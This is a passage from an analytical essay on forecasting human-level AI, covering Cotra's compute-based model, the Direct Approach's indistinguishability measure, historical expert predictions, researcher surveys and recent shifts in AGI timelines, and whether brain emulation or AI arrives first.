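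The replies have held up fairly well. As Astral Codex Ten points out, AI has improved since 2020 largely because of more computing power, and measuring progress by computing power has worked. The choice of anchors also made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so a model with only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date.

Cotra's main mistake was about algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make each unit of computing about 1.3 times as effective every year, but the later estimate is 3 times. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective computing (the amount available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

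Cotra warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she suspected that progress would be harder on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark. But matching an old program is easy, and algorithms have improved much faster at the frontier.

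Chess programs show the same problem with measuring progress, because whether hardware or algorithms look more important depends on the level of play chosen as the target. By one estimate, the algorithms of the 2010s could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while newer hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand, which makes hardware look far more important. But the old algorithms can hardly match the programs of 2015 on any hardware, so algorithms look more important if the target is 2015-level play.

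A better estimate of algorithmic progress would have moved Cotra's date much closer to today's forecasts. She also used single values instead of ranges for the rates of progress, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

The paradigm change Yudkowsky expected has not arrived, but Astral Codex Ten finds a better argument in his essay. Either existing methods would succeed early, or they would be so slow that someone would find better ones first, and in both cases AI would arrive before the 2050s. This repeats the reasoning about several routes and is the most convincing part of his case. But it leaves out the possibility that existing methods stall and nobody finds a replacement for decades, and a forecaster has to give that some weight too.

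### The Direct Approach

A different method, which became known as the Direct Approach, doesn't use the brain at all. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model from a person. They called a model's score on this measure its k-performance.

They began with the scaling formula. If its floor, E, is the unpredictability of human writing itself, then the gap between a model's loss and the floor, L − E, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. The gap is usually given in nats, which are natural-log units.

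The judge at first knows only how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. If the first token is twice as likely to come from the model as from a person, the second three times and the third twice, the odds after three tokens are 12 to 1 that the model wrote them. The odds go up and down as the text goes on, but if the model is writing, their logarithm rises by roughly L − E per token on average. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore about

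n ≈ ln(odds required) / (L − E)

With a gap of 0.1 nats per token, the judge needs about 46 tokens (4.6 / 0.1), or two to three sentences, to reach odds of 100 to 1. Halving the gap doubles the number of tokens, so a better model can write more before the judge reaches those odds.

No real judge knows these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that people need a constant multiple of the text an ideal judge needs, and they called this multiple the slowdown factor. They proposed measuring it by paying volunteers to uncover a passage one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it. Without such data, Epoch AI polled its own staff and got a median estimate of 53.

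Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, roughly estimated the slowdown factor from the two-minute chat game that more than 1.5 million people played. Players judged correctly 60% to 70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens, which suggests a factor between 5 and 14. But the game used several models, and Liu had to guess the loss of the only one whose training cost he could estimate.

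| Gap, in nats per token | Ideal judge | Judge 10 times slower | Judge 53 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 tokens | 460 | 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 920 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 4,600 | 24,000 |

To estimate the computing needed for transformative AI, Epoch AI took the average length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as the length of text that would matter. By Liu's version of the scaling formula, a model would need about 3 × 10²⁸ operations of training to go undetected for that long by a judge who is 53 times slower than ideal. If the judge were only 10 times slower, the model would need about 2 × 10³³, some 50,000 times as many. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the judge's assumed slowness, which came from an office poll.

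The estimate is also sensitive to the constants in the scaling formula. The 2024 corrections reduced Chinchilla's estimated gap above the floor from 0.25 to about 0.15 nats, so an ideal judge would need 31 tokens to detect it instead of 18. The gap is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in either can change it a lot.

A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's plainer account of the method, raised another problem. The formula describes average loss on web text, so if a company has already used all the scientific papers it can get, adding more web pages might keep lowering that average without making the model better at science. Barnett thought the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, but that the existing models were probably worse.

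### Enough, but not required

Barnett and Besiroglu's main assumption is that a model must be as competent as an expert if nobody can tell the two apart. If the model's papers contained weaker arguments, a judge could use that to identify it. This requires a judge who looks for weaknesses, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow theirs unlimited time and any tools. Jones and Bergen's judges were very different, since they mostly made small talk.

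A model could also write a convincing scientific paper about an experiment that nobody had run, so Barnett's account requires papers to be good and free of fraud. A judge might have to repeat the experiment to check this. A model that passed such a judge's test would probably have large effects on the world, provided that it was cheap enough to run and legal to use.

But a model doesn't have to pass the test to have large effects. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that plays Go extremely well in a style that no person would use. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it would also have failed at once because it mixed English and Chinese. Nuño Sempere made the same point in a review for Epoch AI and concluded that the method gives an upper bound on the computing needed, but only if the scaling laws continue to hold. Training on problems with checkable answers has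 made the bound looser, because it improves a model without making its writing more like a person's.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* roughly adjusts for the possibility of a shortcut by moving every estimate of the computation required two sevenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, toward 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time. A requirement of 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰, for example. The model then combines these adjusted estimates with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, and its latest version gives a median of 2029 for transformative AI. Epoch AI warns that this forecast is not its authors' overall view.

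Liu used the same theory of the judge but estimated that training a scaled-up GPT to write papers like a scientist's would cost about 200 years of the world's GDP. He was therefore virtually certain that the first human-level AI would be something else. He calculated the cost of the existing method, while Epoch AI's model assumes that algorithms and hardware keep improving.

Those assumptions can move the date by decades. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model gave a median of 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of that model's inputs with figures from a forecasting tournament. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' figures and to 2065 with figures from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The tournament didn't forecast how much computing transformative AI would need, so that part of the model stayed the same.

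## What happened to forecasts once the text route worked?

The models in the last section calculate a date for human-level AI from assumptions about computing, but most dates are personal judgements. People have published forecasts since 1950. Before language models, forecasters tended to expect machines to pass the Turing test and reach human-level intelligence at about the same time. Language models have now passed five-minute and 15-minute versions of the test, but most researchers still think human-level AI is in the future.

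### Forecasts from before language models

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Shane Legg published his forecast on the last day of 2011, about a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Steve Potter gave his in the 2015 conversation with AI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), also reports an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI. For the polls, the table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI.

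| Forecast | Passing the Turing test | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000, for a five-minute game | No date |
| Kurzweil | By 2029 | About the same time, since he treats a valid pass as proof of it |
| Conference poll, 2009 | 2040 | 2045, for research worthy of a Nobel Prize |
| Legg, 2011 | No separate date | Mean of 2028, most likely year 2025 |
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | No separate date | 2040, for doing most professions as well as a typical human |
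| Potter, 2015 | No date for a typed test | After 2115, for a robot butler that can convince you it is human |

Of these dates, only Turing's has fully passed. Jones and Bergen's judges were right in 27% of their games against GPT-4.5 with a persona and 64% without one, both below the 70% maximum Turing predicted. GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, so his forecast was about 25 years too early.

The storage Turing thought necessary, about 125 megabytes, was ordinary by 2000, but nobody knew what program to put in it. LLaMA-3.1-405B takes up about 6,500 times as much storage, at 16 bits per parameter. Turing also believed that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which would be optimistic even now.

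Kurzweil's bet with Kapor remains open until 2029 because none of the Turing test passes so far meets its terms. His record is mixed. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers grade the predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

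The 2009 conference poll was too cautious about language. Its respondents expected a machine to pass a school exam for nine-year-olds in 2030, and language models could do that by 2023. Their forecast for the Turing test was also about 15 years too late, if short versions of the test count.

The year Legg thought most likely has passed without any agreement that human-level AI exists, but this does little to refute his forecast, which he had spread over many years. He has also kept to it, and in the interview The Decoder reported, he gave a 50% chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028.

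Legg also made a smaller prediction that is easier to check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Nobody had built one by then. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022. It could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. Legg also said that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and apply its understanding of one game to another. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 go some way towards this, although those games are simple and turn-based.

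Potter's forecast can't be judged yet. Passing a test in typed conversation is hardly evidence against it, because a robot butler would have to look and move like a person as well as talk like one.

### What experts expected to work

Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to building machines that could carry out most human professions. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

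| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine abilities such as memory and planning in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
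| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever work | 17.8% |

Language models combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, and between 35% and 40% of respondents chose each of these. The most popular answer was the study of the mind, and learning from text was not on the list.

Opinion on brain emulation depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. At two Oxford conferences on general AI, 46% of respondents chose it, but none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did. Only 29 of those 100 researchers replied, so the result is compatible with support of up to about 10%, still far below 46%. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap, so emulation's overall support of 29% is probably due in large part to the choice of audience. No other approach, including large datasets, differed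 significantly between the groups.

The approaches people favoured had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave. People who expected emulation to matter should have been thinking about microscopes, and people who expected datasets to matter should have been thinking about data, so we might expect their dates to differ. The lack of correlation suggests that many respondents did not get their dates by thinking through a particular route.

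An older poll, taken at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, shows how closely some people tied machine thought to neuroscience. The organisers asked when we would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Half of the 89 respondents answered a hundred years or more, or never. They could still be right about the brain even if their answers are no guide to when a machine will be able to do the same work.

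### How reliable the early forecasts were

Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable tasks, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback because it has never been built. They also distinguished grind, which is progress through a lot of work and money, from insight. People can estimate grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. People who argue that AI will arrive when computers are as fast as brains treat the problem as pure grind, and usually give no reason to think it needs no insight.

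A study of 95 dated predictions made since 1950 found that even experts often gave dates fifty years apart. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so the popular theory that forecasters choose a date just before their own deaths did not hold up.

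This is a good reason to distrust any exact forecast date, but a weaker reason to think that forecasters always say "in twenty years". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the finding rests on a limited dataset, and Armstrong had to convert vague phrases such as "within thirty years" into single dates himself.

### How the surveys moved

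AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions four times, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion changed. The table shows the year by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance.

| Survey taken | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
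| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first column comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which describes the 2023 survey, puts the change since 2022 at 13 years, so it must count the earlier date as 2060. Such small differences are not important. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

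The gap between the columns is a much bigger problem. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. In the latest survey they are 2042 for every task and 2098 for all occupations, and that 56-year gap is far larger than the change in either date since 2016. The people who ran the survey don't know why. Some respondents may think of a job as more than its tasks, or may find the phrase "all occupations" more daunting than "every task". Anyone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers should also mention their 2098 forecast.

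The definition also matters when comparing surveys. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, surveyed in 2012 and 2013, gave a date of 2040, slightly earlier than the date AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2024. Opinion may still have changed between the surveys, because Müller and Bostrom asked only about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human, and 72 of their 170 respondents came from conferences on general AI.

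The 2024 survey also has limits. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026, and predate DeepSeek-R1 and later developments.

The survey record only partly fits the "always twenty years away" theory. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the distance has not stayed constant. But 18 years is well within the range where the failed predictions clustered, and a shorter distance does not by itself show that the newest date is more reliable.

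### Current forecasts and their definitions

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 80%, and a median year of 2050 if it happens at all. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' forecast implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although people often quote that year as the date by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not.

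That is still a large change for superforecasters. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. The two questions differ, so a change of mind may explain only part of the increase. Domain experts and superforecasters have also tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

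The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focuses on an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simplest method starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

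months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today and U is the uplift needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and the doubling time is five months. This takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings, over 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today. Starting from 1.04 would take 8.9 doublings and give a date of spring 2030.

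The result is therefore less sensitive to today's uplift than one might expect, but it depends on the trend continuing. One source for the doubling time is a set of surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of their own speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People may be poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Kokotajlo also finds support in comparing events with *AI 2027*. Progress has gone at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and a pace of 75% would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. All the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

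The table lists these dates alongside forecasts on two Metaculus questions as of July 2026 and a median from respondents to a forecasting survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, from the pace of *AI 2027* | A company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | Mid-2027 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes a typed Turing test, two written tests and a video game | August 2028 |
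| AI Futures Project's 2025 survey | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | A system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and can assemble a model car, among other things | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

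Some of the differences between these forecasts come from definitions. An Automated Coder could exist years before a robot that can build a model car, so Kokotajlo and a Metaculus forecaster could both be right. But the AI Futures survey and the AI Impacts survey used similar definitions and got dates 12 years apart. One possible reason is that people who volunteer to forecast AI progress for a group that expects it to be fast are likely to share that expectation.

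### Sooner, later, sooner again

Forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction since language models took off. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published at least two precise dates for when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, but Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the Direct Approach, did not.

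The trend reversed in 2025. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later, as did Metaculus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Then, between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new date moved it earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) links each of the three periods to the companies in the news at the time, first OpenAI, then xAI, Meta and Google, and then Anthropic.

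This pattern should worry anyone relying on the latest date. If forecasters had already taken all the evidence into account, new evidence would be as likely to move them one way as the other, and they would not all move the same way after each impressive release. Forecasters also influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a longer doubling time than the surveys suggested partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher.

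### Did language models move the dates?

The timing suggests that language models moved the forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines being able to do every task moved by only two years, although computing power and investment were growing quickly. It then moved by 12 years between the 2022 survey, which closed before ChatGPT came out, and the October 2023 survey. Chip prices did not change so abruptly in that year, but researchers could now talk to a language model.

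International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that he and others had expected AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now be only a few years away. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent much of his career trying to understand how the brain learns, said in 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason was that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, which made him think that its learning method might be better than the brain's.

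But computing and text can't be fully separated, since nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the computers of 2010. Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how they interact. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she now thought that training with very short feedback, as in predicting text, was more likely to be enough. She expected about as much computing to be available as before, but thought a method that needed less of it might work.

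Reading text explains less of the recent movement in forecasts. Many forecasts moved later in 2025 even as investment kept rising, so money alone did not bring dates forward. The forecasts that moved earlier in 2026 relied heavily on AI's progress in programming, where reinforcement learning works well. The AI Futures Project now bases its dates on how much AI speeds up coding, company revenue and the length of coding tasks AI can complete, none of which measures how well a model predicts text.

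Many researchers also doubt that the present approach is enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Of these, 22.3% think AGI, defined as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already exists, and another 43.7% expect it within five years. Yet 52.4% think it requires a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% are sure that current methods are enough. Since 66% think AGI is already here or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must both believe that and think a breakthrough is necessary. The sample is too small for the exact shares to mean much, but people who expect AGI soon clearly don't always believe that language models are enough to reach it.

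### AI or emulation first?

In 2008 it was reasonable to think that brain emulation might succeed first. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it could be achieved by extending existing technologies, but did not think the same of AI. Armstrong and Sotala likewise considered emulation one of the few plans with a convincing case that it needed only hard work, not new insights.

The economist Robin Hanson made the fullest argument that brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI in *The Age of Em* (2016). He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved toward human level in the past 20 years, and they typically answered 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. Emulation needed only better scanners, better models of brain cells and faster computers, and Hanson thought it might arrive within about a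 century.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each speciality must reach human level separately, at its past speed. Language models proved that assumption wrong, because one method improved translation, programming, question answering and mathematics together. Asking specialists about their own fields could not have revealed this in advance.

Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and delays could add 20 to 50 years. Every median in the table of current forecasts is earlier than the optimistic date, except the Forecasting Research Institute's. Emulation would come first only if it kept to an optimistic schedule and AI took longer than most forecasters expect.

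Some people still want brain emulation to catch up. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) revisited emulation because AI progress had accelerated, in the hope that software based directly on human brains would share human values. That hope is a reason to fund emulation, but it isn't evidence that emulation will arrive soon.

AI could shorten the wait for brain emulation. Besides tracing neurons, it might help fit brain models to recordings or design experiments, but the laboratory work would be much harder to speed up. An AI that could speed that up too, by inventing new instruments and running the laboratories, would probably already be human-level. The more emulation depends on such an AI, the less likely it is to be the first route to human-level AI.
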